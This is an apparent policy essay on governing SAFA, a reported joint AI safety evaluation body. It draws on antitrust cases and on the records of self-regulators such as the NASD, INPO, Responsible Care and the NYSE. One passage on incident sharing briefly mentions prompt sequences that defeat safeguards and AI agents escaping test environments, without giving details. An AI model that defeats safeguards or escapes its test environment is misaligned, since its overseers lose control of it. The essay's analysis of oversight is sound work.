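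In their general guidelines of 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission promised not to challenge most collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20 per cent of the market, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and asked for public comments on a replacement in February 2026 (Justice Department announcement). In July they were still working on it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The promise would not have helped SAFA anyway, because its three founders almost certainly hold more than 20 per cent of any market for frontier models.

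Woodward pointed instead to a 2014 statement in which the two agencies told companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks, such as malware signatures, with little antitrust risk. This information helps every recipient defend itself and contains nothing about prices, output or business plans. In 2015, Congress passed a time-limited antitrust exemption for such exchanges.

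Much of SAFA's planned incident reporting would fit this model. A lab could tell the others that a certain sequence of prompts defeats a safeguard, or that agents had found a way out of a common type of test environment. If the report also named an unreleased model, its training stage and its expected launch, rivals would learn the lab's plans. The body could remove those details before passing the report on.

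### Three joint bodies in court

In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a small manufacturer challenged the American Gas Association's private seal of approval, which the association put on gas burners that passed its tests. The association's members included gas utilities, pipeline companies and makers of burners. Radiant Burners' ceramic heater failed the tests twice, although the company said it was safer and more efficient than some approved models. The company claimed that the association had no objective standards and that competitors influenced the tests. After the heater failed, utilities refused to supply gas for use in it.

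The lower courts dismissed the case, and the Supreme Court revived it in a short unsigned opinion. The decisive fact was the refusal to supply gas, which could drive Radiant Burners out of the market whatever buyers thought of its heater. The Court assumed that the company's claims were true and did not decide whether anyone had rigged the tests. A court might treat the refusal less harshly today, because since *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985) plaintiffs have usually had to show that a joint venture controls something its competitors need before a court condemns an exclusion without examining its effects.

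The same situation could arise fairly easily with an AI body. Google is both a founder of SAFA and one of the largest cloud providers. If Google decided alone not to host a dangerous model, section 1 would rarely apply. But if SAFA's members agreed not to host any model on their clouds without SAFA's approval, they would be in much the same position as the gas utilities.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a letter interpreting the society's boiler safety code, which most states had adopted into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, until Hydrolevel began to win customers with a device that included a time delay. John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the society's subcommittee on the part of the code covering these devices. He and others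 from his company met the subcommittee's chairman, Thomas Hardin, to plan an inquiry about time delays. McDonnell & Miller sent the inquiry, the society's staff passed it to Hardin, and Hardin wrote a reply implying that a delay was dangerous. The reply went out on the society's letterhead without a subcommittee vote, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff showed it to customers.

Hydrolevel eventually found out and asked the society to correct the letter. James, by then chairman of the subcommittee, helped draft part of the reply, which stood by the original interpretation. The Supreme Court held the society liable by 6 votes to 3, although the society had gained nothing and its leadership had not approved the scheme. James and Hardin had appeared to speak for the society, and the Court reasoned that the threat of damages would push it to prevent such abuses.

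This ruling affects more of an evaluation body's design than the other two do, because the harm came from a routine reply that two people controlled, not from a board vote. SAFA's equivalent might be an email from a technical committee saying that a competitor's way of filtering training data does not meet the standard. A majority of independent directors would offer little protection if they never saw the email.

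The third case concerned whether rivals could jointly govern a shared body at all. In the 1990s thousands of banks owned Visa and MasterCard, and many of the largest belonged to both. The Justice Department sued in 1998, arguing that banks had little reason to make the two networks compete if they helped govern one while issuing many of the other's cards. It also challenged rules that let a bank issue both Visa cards and MasterCards but threatened to expel it for issuing American Express or Discover cards.

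The trial judge rejected the claim about governance in 2001 because the government had not proved that the overlap harmed competition or consumers. She struck down the exclusionary rules, and the federal appeals court in New York upheld her decision in *United States v. Visa* (2003). Visa and Mastercard together handled about three quarters of American card spending, and no large American bank had been willing to give up its membership to issue an American Express card. After the courts removed the rules, banks including Citibank agreed to issue American Express cards. Shared governance by competitors is therefore not illegal in itself, but the banks could not use their joint ownership to stop each other from dealing with outsiders.

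### Terms for outsiders

These cases suggest rules that founders could put in a constitution. The most important is that any developer who meets published terms can join, and the founders cannot veto its application. The Supreme Court imposed a similar rule in *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912). Several railroads jointly owned the bridges and terminals that trains needed to cross the Mississippi at St Louis, and a new owner could join only if all of them agreed. The Court let the association survive but ordered it to admit other railroads on reasonable terms and to give non-members service on nearly equal terms. The same duty would apply to a compute body only if its machines were as hard to replace as those bridges, and most AI developers can still rent computing elsewhere.

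Fees can exclude outsiders as effectively as a veto. Suppose a body costs $30 million a year and has three founders with annual revenue of $40 billion each and a newcomer with $100 million. If the four split the cost equally, the newcomer pays $7.5 million, or 7.5 per cent of its revenue. If they pay in proportion to revenue, it pays about $25,000. The body could also test non-members' models, so that a small company could get results without spending staff time on committees.

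Open membership also carries a risk, because companies can recruit new members to win a vote. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote at its annual meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its model code. The proposal to include plastic conduit failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court upheld the liability of Allied Tube, one of the steel makers. An evaluation body could prevent this by closing its voting list well before a meeting and fixing the share of votes each type of member holds, so that three closed labs with many subsidiaries could not outvote everyone else.

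A rejected developer also needs to be able to appeal to people who took no part in the decision, which Hydrolevel could not do. The body should tell a developer when someone asks for a ruling that affects its product, give the developer written reasons and let it respond to them. At least two people without ties to a competitor should sign any interpretation of the standard, and the recusal rules should cover committees and staff as well as directors. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court held an exchange liable for cutting off a broker's telephone lines without notice or a hearing. It later ruled that failing to hold a hearing is not illegal in itself, but a body's decisions are much easier to defend if it can show that its procedure was fair.

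Finally, the constitution can limit what the body does. It can bar members from discussing release dates, prices, customers or training budgets, and require a lawyer to attend meetings where these topics might come up. It can leave members free to hire other evaluators and join other bodies, since a ban on either would resemble Visa's rules. Where possible, the body can write standards that specify results and let each developer choose its methods. For example, a standard could require that a model give no useful help to someone building a biological weapon. An open-weight developer might meet it by removing dangerous material from the training data, even though it could not monitor its users.

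Similar considerations would apply under European law. Under the European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, participation should be unrestricted, procedures transparent and access to the finished standard fair. The labs also sell their models in Europe, where neither an American exemption nor a business review letter would protect them.

These safeguards mainly protect competitors and customers. A rival whose model SAFA wrongly failed could sue for its lost sales. But if SAFA passed every model after a weak test, no competitor would lose a sale, and the Sherman Act would offer little help to anyone harmed by one of those models.

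## Do bodies run by their owners go easy on them?

The risk that an evaluation body will pass its founders' models after weak tests depends on how owners behave when they control a body that judges them. Brokers, chemical companies and nuclear utilities have all run bodies that judge their own members. The brokers' body protected its most powerful members for years, while the utilities' body criticised one member so severely that the company's president resigned soon afterwards.

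### Why members might choose weak enforcement

DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, modelled a self-regulatory organisation that polices fraud by its members. The organisation chooses how often to investigate members and how heavily to punish them, and the members then compete for customers under those rules. They assumed that the organisation aims to make its members as well off as possible.

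A simplified example shows how weak enforcement raises members' profits. Suppose a broker earns a gain of $100 for a client and could hide it. The broker keeps the $100 if nobody investigates and nothing if somebody does. To keep the broker honest, the client has to offer a fee at least as large as the broker's expected gain from cheating. That fee is $10 if the brokers' organisation investigates 90 per cent of such cases and $40 if it investigates 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, competition cannot push the fee below $40, because clients know that a broker charging less would be tempted to steal. By investigating less, the organisation lets its members charge more without any agreement on prices.

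DeMarzo and his co-authors propose solving this problem with a public agency that can also investigate, even if less efficiently. If the agency would step in whenever the organisation checked fewer than 75 per cent of cases, the organisation would check 75 per cent to keep it away, and the fee would fall to $25. The agency would not have to act, although clients would still pay more than the $10 that stricter enforcement would allow. The results of a laboratory experiment, *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight*, matched these predictions. They show that people respond to the incentives as the model assumes, but an experiment with chosen parameters cannot show how strong the incentives are in a real industry.

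The model probably understates the problem for AI. It assumes customers know how lax enforcement is and adjust what they pay, but many of the people an unsafe AI system could harm are not the lab's customers.

### The brokers' association and its dealers

The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor, regulated brokers under SEC supervision and also owned the Nasdaq stock market. Trading on Nasdaq went through market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy a share at one price and sell it at a slightly higher one. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, is a cost to investors and income for market makers. With a spread of 25 cents, a customer who buys 1,000 shares and immediately sells them loses $250.

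Nasdaq prices at the time moved in eighths of a dollar, or 12.5 cents. In *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, Christie and Schultz (1994) found that market makers almost never used odd eighths, such as $20⅛, for 70 of 100 actively traded shares, including Apple. This kept spreads on those shares from falling below 25 cents. Neither trading activity nor the other variables they examined explained the pattern, and they raised the possibility that dealers were tacitly colluding.

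Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to use odd eighths far more often, and average spreads in the three shares fell by nearly half (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994, *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?*). Apple followed on the next trading day.

Godek, in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, disputed the charge of collusion. He argued that brokers often send orders to a preferred dealer whatever price it quotes, so a dealer wins little business by narrowing its spread, and that stable economic differences between shares explain which ones dealers avoided quoting in odd eighths. This may explain why wide spreads lasted so long, but it does not easily explain why they narrowed overnight after a newspaper story.

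The SEC opened an inquiry in late 1994 and published its report in August 1996. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of recorded calls between traders and found that dealers treated avoiding odd eighths as a professional norm. Some harassed colleagues who narrowed a spread, or refused to trade with them. Before May 1994, dealers followed the convention in more than 80 per cent of the American shares in Nasdaq's main tier. The SEC, like the Justice Department, found no sign of an express agreement among all the dealers, but it argued that the convention harmed investors even without one.

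The NASD had known about the dealers' pricing convention since 1990. That June, its Trading Committee discussed a complaint from the New York Stock Exchange about Nasdaq's wide spreads. One member described the convention as an "ethic" of the market, and two others mentioned the phone calls a dealer could expect after breaking it. The committee decided that this was an internal matter for a traders' association. In 1992 a senior executive sent the NASD's management a memo describing the peer pressure and recommending protection for dealers who competed on price, but management did not investigate. After the academic study appeared, the NASD publicly denied the charge and paid for research to discredit it. Its contract with one outside economist allowed it to suppress the results by paying $1,000.

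The NASD's enforcement was also lopsided. Market makers had to honour the prices they displayed, but the NASD acted on a breach only if the victim complained in writing, and the usual penalty was a letter of caution or a small fine. It was much more active against firms that traded heavily through the Small Order Execution System, which automatically filled small customers' orders at the market makers' expense. It set up a dedicated telephone line for complaints about these firms and sent examiners on special sweeps. In New York, committees made up largely of people from market-making firms delayed membership applications from firms that seemed likely to use the system, and imposed conditions that were not in the rules. The SEC did not judge whether individual cases against these firms were justified, but it concluded that the market makers had too much influence over the process.

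This second half of the record is as worrying for SAFA as the first. Owners who control enforcement can be lenient towards themselves and strict towards firms that threaten their business, and a high number of disciplinary cases may hide the leniency. A rule can have the same effect. The NASD limited how far a dealer's spread could exceed the average of the three narrowest. This appeared to protect investors, but a dealer who narrowed its spread could push others over the limit, and the SEC thought this gave dealers another reason to discourage one another from narrowing spreads.

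### What changed in 1996

Before 1996, the NASD's board had seats for investors and for companies listed on Nasdaq, but its by-laws guaranteed brokers a majority. In November 1994 the NASD appointed a committee led by the former senator Warren Rudman, which found that committees below the board held much of the real power. The Trading Committee developed the market's rules, and Rudman's group described it as "quite literally, a traders' committee". District committees of brokers decided whether the staff could bring a disciplinary case and then judged the case.

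Rudman's committee recommended moving the stock market and the regulatory work into separate subsidiaries, with the public holding at least half the seats on all three boards. The NASD largely agreed. Its main board got a majority from outside the industry, and the boards of the two subsidiaries had equal numbers of industry and outside directors. The SEC's settlement, which the NASD accepted without admitting or denying the findings, went further into how the body worked:

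- District committees lost their power to veto disciplinary cases.
- Legally trained hearing officers began to preside over the hearings, although people from the industry kept a majority on each panel.
- The staff became independent in disciplinary and regulatory matters where members' commercial interests might intrude.
- The NASD promised $100 million over five years, mainly for surveillance and enforcement, including a record of every order from its receipt to its completion.

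From January 1997, the SEC also phased in order-handling rules that brought prices from rival electronic networks into Nasdaq's published quotes (Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb, 2003). Investors therefore gained from competition as well as from the new board, and the later fall in spreads is weak evidence about which mattered more.

The NASD case fits the model of DeMarzo and his co-authors in one respect. From 1991 to 1994 the NASD brought six formal cases against its larger members for failing to honour their quotes, and 22 for late or inaccurate trade reports. In 1995, once it knew that the SEC was concerned about both problems, it brought 13 cases over quotes and 16 over trade reports. But the case also shows that a public regulator can oversee a self-regulator for decades without posing a credible threat. The SEC already had the power to censure the NASD, and it admitted that it shared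 responsibility for overseeing the market. The threat began to work when an academic study, press coverage and several class actions drew the SEC's attention.

### FINRA's record

The NASD later sold Nasdaq, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. The new body had no stock market to protect, and public governors now hold half the seats on its board, but complaints of leniency have continued. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it, and that whistleblowers have said it does little about problem brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase.

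The most specific criticism concerns the "restricted" label, which FINRA can give to high-risk firms to warn investors. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firm in the first year after it gained this power. Using public records of customer complaints, regulatory incidents and ties to brokers from expelled firms, SLCG identified at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve the label. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it has an interest in finding neglected misconduct, and it had to infer FINRA's judgement from public data. The rule also gives FINRA a partial defence, because a firm that meets the criteria for the first time has one chance to avoid the label by cutting staff. Some firms may therefore have avoided it that way, although it would be surprising if all of them had.

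FINRA's former enforcement chief Brad Bennett has a different complaint, that fines are too low. He said some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to spend what compliance requires. FINRA has since ordered larger penalties, including its largest ever, roughly $70 million from the trading app Robinhood in 2021. That was about 4 per cent of Robinhood's revenue for the year, a serious cost but hardly a threat to the business.

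The record suggests that a board balanced between industry and public representatives removes the crudest favouritism but does not make the largest members fear the body. It does not prove that FINRA is more lenient than a government agency would be, since critics often make the same complaint about the SEC.

### Responsible Care

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, had no public regulator behind it and hardly any penalties. It began in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. Nash, who has studied trade associations' environmental codes, finds that they appear in industries that the public and the government regard as unsafe,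 untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Frontier AI companies are in a very similar position.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt the programme, which had six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes specified procedures but left each company to choose its own pollution targets. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

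King and Lenox used the government's Toxic Release Inventory, in which American factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996, so they could see what happened before and after the programme began. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, but these were large and owned about a third of the factories. The comparison had three steps:

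1. They weighted each chemical by its danger, using the amount whose accidental release a company must report. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much.
2. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit. A factory's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate.
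3. They averaged the scores of each company's factories, weighted by production, and compared how fast members and non-members improved from one year to the next.

Companies that polluted more than others in their branch were more likely to be members of the programme, as were companies in dirtier branches. Members then improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they warned against concluding that membership made companies worse. They were more confident that membership had not made companies better. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but improvement sped up after 1990 mainly among companies outside the programme.

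The study measured only emissions, while Responsible Care also covered accidents, transport and relations with neighbours. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier. Even so, the finding is hard for supporters of voluntary codes to dismiss, because a programme meant to raise standards should have had some effect on the industry's main environmental problem.

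King and Lenox suggest that companies can use membership as a "smoke screen" that makes careful and careless members look alike. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2007) reach a related theoretical result in *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation*. When a firm gives customers reason for suspicion, they normally punish it by leaving. Investigations by a self-regulatory organisation can replace this penalty, which helps the firms and leaves customers worse off. A SAFA seal could have the same effect if buyers stopped asking which lab had the better safety record.

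By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's codes with a management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King has since written in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with a direct part in the reform. He now thinks programmes work when outsiders can coerce the members and impartial parties check compliance.

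### The nuclear utilities

The best case for owner control is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). American utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, and their own executives make up its board. Joseph Rees named his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant might have led the government to close them all.

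INPO sends teams of its own staff and experts from other utilities to inspect each plant, usually every year or two, and grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives see them at a yearly meeting, where a low grade embarrasses the head of a badly run plant in front of colleagues whose businesses he is endangering. A low grade also costs money, because the utilities own a mutual insurer that requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

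The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the strengths and limits of this system. INPO's president, Zack Pate, recounted the history in a confidential letter of 11 January 1988 to a committee of the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's operator. The company's president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The package (Austin, 1988) gives a rare view of INPO's private work.

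| Date | What happened at Peach Bottom |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds declining performance and warns the chief executive |
| December 1985 | INPO grades the plant 5 and tells the chief executive that standards are unacceptably low |
| April 1986 | Pate meets the two top executives privately after operators mishandle control rods |
| October 1986 | INPO inspects again, sees some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
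| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut after reports that operators slept on duty |
| September 1987 | INPO lowers the grade to 5 again |
| January 1988 | Pate writes to the board's committee |

INPO's treatment of Peach Bottom is strong evidence that a body run by its owners can be candid with one of them. INPO gave the plant the lowest grade well before the shutdown and kept returning to the same problems. After the shutdown it told the board's committee that management's basic approach had not changed and that any improvements were unlikely to last. When Philadelphia Electric refused to show INPO its internal investigation, Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to see it. The interviews included an account of everyone in the control room being asleep at once. TMIA, a campaign group from the Three Mile Island area, records that Austin resigned on 3 February, after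 INPO's criticisms were published, and also cites a reported loss of $58 million from the shutdown. The chief executive, J. L. Everett, still signed the company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* (1988) later that month, but Joseph Paquette was chief executive by the time the company reported its progress to the NRC.

But the plant ran for 15 months between its first grade of 5 and the shutdown. INPO could not close it, and the private warnings did not change its management. The NRC closed it, and Pate's own chronology attributes the order to reports of sleeping operators. The plant's neighbours had no access to the grade. INPO's power over the company grew sharply once the reactors were off and the company needed the NRC's consent to restart them.

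King and Lenox accept Rees's explanation that INPO succeeded because the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". On this account, INPO supplied the detailed knowledge and relied on the NRC for force. INPO could threaten a stubborn utility with the regulator, and according to King and Lenox it twice showed one of its own plant assessments to the NRC.

*Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight (POGO), gives a much less flattering picture of the NRC in the 1980s and 1990s. The title comes from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had left the industry to regulate itself. POGO found that, of the 62 safety issues the NRC had ranked as high priority since 1984, the agency had closed 33 without requiring any change. Some of those closures may have been sound, since an agency can study a suspected fault and decide that it is harmless.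 Still, POGO's evidence suggests that the NRC deferred to the industry on many general questions, even though it could close a particular plant.

INPO's effect is hard to measure. American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90 per cent in 2002, which suggests that utilities became much better at running them. But in the same period the NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and stronger companies bought some of the weaker plants. INPO and the NRC also both missed corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid and left only a thin lining to hold in the pressure.

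### Which conditions hold for the labs

Four conditions help explain why these bodies behaved so differently: how much one owner's failure hurts the others, whether a public regulator backs the body, what penalties the body can impose, and how hard its owners compete.

| | NASD before 1996 | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO in the 1980s | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Weak, since wide spreads paid the dealers | Strong, since the public blamed the whole industry | Very strong, since one accident could close every plant | Moderate |
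| Public regulator | The SEC, which was slow to act | None for the codes | The NRC, which could close a plant | None |
| Penalties | Fines and expulsion, seldom severe for market makers | Expulsion, not used | Peer pressure, insurance costs, the threat of the NRC | Publicity and expulsion |
| Competition | Limited by the convention on prices | Strong | Weak, since most utilities were local monopolies | Intense |
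| Treatment of owners | Lenient to market makers, strict to firms they disliked | Lenient | Strict in private | Not yet known |

Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four conditions with much confidence, but they do show that neither a shared reputation nor formal powers are enough on their own. Responsible Care's members shared a reputation, and the programme still failed to improve them. The NASD had a regulator and real penalties, and it still protected its market makers. INPO met all four conditions.

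Frontier labs have some shared interest in preventing a catastrophe, because one caused by any lab's model would probably bring laws that bind all of them. A smaller failure at one lab can instead help its rivals, because a company can switch to another lab's model in days, whereas a household in the 1980s could not change its electricity supplier after a scandal at Peach Bottom. The owners of SAFA might therefore agree on preventing disasters but have little reason to be strict about smaller failures.

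Competition is the condition where the labs differ most from the utilities. A utility that told INPO about a mistake lost no customers to the others, and it could usually recover approved safety costs through regulated prices. Shirley Ann Jackson, who chaired the NRC, warned in 1996 that more competition in electricity might push companies to cut costs until safety suffered. Labs already face that pressure. Their rivalry may not make them strict with each other, since the market makers were rivals too and preferred a convention that paid them all.

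The labs have one advantage over the brokers and the chemical companies because their group is small. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that free riding is easier in a large group because the whole industry bears the cost when one company neglects its share. In a body of three, each founder would quickly notice if another stopped cooperating. But the small size also makes it easier for them to trade favours in private, which would have been hard for Responsible Care's more than 100 members.

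The most serious gap is the lack of a regulator. The theory and the cases suggest that self-regulators become stricter when a public body can step in. SAFA could not threaten a stubborn lab with a regulator the way INPO could threaten a utility with the NRC. The labs could copy some of INPO's other methods without a law, by showing grades to all the founders' chief executives and asking insurers to reflect them in premiums, which would probably help a little.

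### What evidence would settle it

Once an evaluation body is operating, outside testers could check it with the method used in the Gujarat back-checks. For SAFA, they could examine a random sample of the models it had passed. Serious faults in four of 20 models from the founders and one of 20 from other developers would suggest favouritism, although the difference could be due to chance in samples this small. Four faults in each group would suggest that the tests were weak for everyone. If an evaluation body failed many outsiders' models that later proved sound, it would be repeating the NASD's treatment of the firms its market makers disliked. Three founders may release only a handful of frontier models each year, so it could take several years to collect enough cases.

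SAFA's changes to its own rules would provide quicker evidence. If it published every change to a test or threshold, along with the models then awaiting a result, outsiders could see whether standards loosened when a founder was about to fail. If a founder delayed a profitable model because of SAFA's finding, when no law required it to, that would be better evidence that owner control can work than any number of passing results.

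The most revealing evidence about the NASD came from committee minutes, internal memos and recordings of traders' calls. The SEC obtained the recordings by subpoena. A court or a congressional committee could demand similar records from SAFA in a particular dispute, but under the plan reported in September, no public body would be assigned to read them routinely.

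## Who chooses the independent directors and the officers

After the 1996 reforms, people from outside the industry held a majority on the NASD's main board. Such a majority protects the public only if its members can vote against the owners without risking their seats, pay or reappointment.

### A nine-seat board

Suppose an evaluation body has a board of nine: four owner directors, four independent directors and the chief executive. Neither the owner directors nor the independent directors have a majority. But if the owners hire the chief executive and can dismiss her, she has a strong reason to side with them in close votes, which would give them five of the nine votes.

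Letting the whole board hire and dismiss her has limited benefit, because she would have to withdraw from a vote on her own dismissal. That would leave four owner directors and four independents, and a tie keeps her in the job. If the owners picked her before the independents joined, the independents cannot remove her on their own, and she knows that the owner directors protect her.

The founders can solve this by making the chief executive a non-voting member and giving her vote to a fifth independent director. Independent directors then hold five of the nine votes. She still attends, presents and answers questions, so the board keeps her knowledge. FINRA's chief executive has a vote, and can turn the public governors' lead of one into a tie by siding with the industry.

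If the owners elect all nine directors every year, they can overturn the independents' five-to-four majority by replacing just one independent with someone friendlier to them. They may never have to, because an independent who wants another term can guess which votes would lead them to replace her.

### The New York Stock Exchange in 2003

The New York Stock Exchange had a balanced board for three decades, but its chief executive still gained great influence over the board. The exchange was a member-owned non-profit that ran the market and policed the firms that traded there. After a review in 1971, it divided the board between securities firms and a second group made up of listed companies, investors and the public. It also set up a nominating committee independent of both the members and the board. William Donaldson, the SEC's chairman, gave this history to senators in November 2003, as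 recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Improving the Corporate Governance of the New York Stock Exchange* (2005).

On 27 August 2003 the New York Stock Exchange announced that its directors had unanimously approved a new contract for Richard Grasso, its chairman and chief executive. It had also paid him $139.5 million in deferred pay, savings and retirement benefits, or about $102,000 for each of its 1,366 members' seats. The exchange had not yet finished a governance review that the SEC had requested in March. Donaldson (2003), in *Letter to NYSE Regarding NYSE Executive Compensation*, asked how the board had reached its decision. Grasso resigned on 17 September, and several directors resigned after him.

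The exchange's new leaders hired Dan Webb, a former federal prosecutor, to investigate. He concluded that Grasso had received between $144.5 million and $156.7 million too much, according to Accounting Today's *Grasso's Pay 'Far Beyond Reasonable,' Process Flawed*. Grasso's annual pay totaled about $97.8 million between 1992 and 2002, including about $81.5 million in the last four years. His average rose from roughly $2.3 million a year to more than $20 million. One reason was that the exchange based his pay partly on that of some of the best-paid chief executives in the United States, the NZ Herald reported.

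The directors who set this pay included heads of firms that Grasso regulated. Kenneth Langone, who ran the pay committee for much of the period, headed a brokerage firm. A director in that position has little to gain by voting down the pay of the person who inspects his firm, and the regulator has little reason to be strict with the people who decide his pay. Senator Richard Shelby described the chairman as "essentially paid by the industry that he oversees".

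Donaldson told the senators that Grasso also seemed to have had considerable formal and informal influence over the make-up of the board and its pay committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Grasso Pay Process* reports that three people joined the committee after warning Grasso that they were too busy to attend every meeting. The exchange had even picked the chairman of a financial company that owned a large brokerage as a "public" director.

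The public directors were also at fault. They voted for the 2003 contract, and by then the pay committee's chairman was Carl McCall, a former New York State comptroller. Donaldson doubted that they had all understood how approving one part of the package increased the others. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive and depend on him for information may fail to check him even if none of them works in the industry.

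The case also weakens the argument that owner boards will restrain a body's managers because the owners pay for it. The members were paying, but each bore only a small part of the cost, and the directors who approved it were spending mostly other members' money. Three labs that each paid a third of SAFA's budget would probably watch its chief executive's salary more closely.

It is harder to say whether the pay led to lax regulation. In the same year the SEC found serious abuses on the trading floor, where firms had put their own trades ahead of their customers', and Donaldson spoke of a "distressing breakdown" in oversight. The timing does not show that one failure caused the other.

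Grasso rejected Webb's findings, and the new leaders who commissioned the report had a reason to distance themselves from him. New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued Grasso and Langone in 2004 to recover some of the money. In 2008 the state's courts dismissed the remaining claims, partly because the exchange had become a for-profit company, and Grasso kept his pay.

### The exchange's new constitution

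The interim chairman, John Reed, replaced almost all of the old board. The exchange's members approved his plan in November 2003, and the SEC approved it in December. The table draws on the SEC's *NYSE Rulemaking* (2003).

| | Old constitution | New constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Board | 24 directors and up to three managers | Six to 12 independent directors, the chairman and the chief executive |
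| Role of brokers and listed companies | Seats on the board | Seats on a separate advisory board of 20 to 25 |
| Directors' terms | Two years, staggered | One year |
| Chief executive's pay | Set by a committee that included heads of member firms | Set by independent directors; the exchange publishes the pay of its five best-paid officers |
| Regulation of members | Under the chief executive | Under a chief regulatory officer who reports to a committee of independent directors |

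The new rules also barred officers from recommending anyone for the board or its committees unless the directors asked them to. That restriction addressed Grasso's influence over appointments more directly than the ban on brokers did.

But the members still elected the directors. Several people who wrote to the SEC doubted that a board could oversee firms that voted for it, and one wanted the SEC to appoint the directors in charge of regulation, as it appoints the members of the audit regulator, the PCAOB. Donaldson answered that the members would not dare to damage the exchange's integrity, and that the SEC could step in if they did. SAFA's founders could make the first argument, but they could not point to a regulator with the power to step in.

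A different critic feared that members might leave for other markets if they lost their voice on the board, and argued that taking part made regulation more "palatable" to them. This is a serious concern for SAFA, whose members could leave far more easily than a New York broker could. The exchange kept its members after the change, but it had a dominant market to offer them. Its new constitution was also tested only briefly, because the exchange became part of a for-profit group in 2006 and its regulatory arm joined FINRA in 2007.

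### Nominating the independents

When each seat has only one candidate, the nominator has more power than the voters. The founders can give the power to nominate to the owners, the independent directors already in office, or an outside body.

The new exchange gave most of the power to choose board candidates to a committee of independent directors. The brokers on the advisory board could recommend a fifth of the candidates, with a minimum of two. Members who disliked the official list could nominate a rival candidate with 40 signatures, or a whole slate with 100. One critic objected that the board would be self-perpetuating because directors would choose their own successors.

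Letting independent directors nominate their successors keeps the owners out, but it also preserves the founders' first choice for years. The exchange's first independent directors were chosen under transitional rules that suspended both the nominating committee and the members' right to propose rival candidates. SAFA's founders would be in the same position, because there would be no independent directors yet to nominate the first ones.

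The labs could choose the independent directors the way parties to a dispute sometimes choose an arbitrator. For example, a national academy of sciences could list eight qualified people, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could each strike out one name. The remaining five would become the independent directors. Each lab could keep out the person it trusts least, but none could choose an ally. If two labs struck out the same person, the academy would drop another name at random. A committee of independent directors could fill later vacancies, but it would have to choose from outside lists.

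Public officials could also appoint some directors. One letter to the SEC proposed that the SEC and an association of state regulators each appoint, every year, one director with a background in securities regulation. One or two such appointments would add directors whom neither the labs nor the sitting directors had picked. But if officials appointed the whole board, a new administration could replace all its members, as it can at the PCAOB.

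### Testing independence

Look-back periods cover past jobs but not other ties to a lab. The exchange therefore combined a list of banned relationships with a broader judgement. Its directors had to decide that each candidate had no material relationship with the exchange, at nomination and at least once a year afterwards, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving Proposed Rule Change* (2005). Directors had to report new ties promptly, and anyone who no longer qualified counted as having resigned, which spares colleagues from voting out somebody they like.

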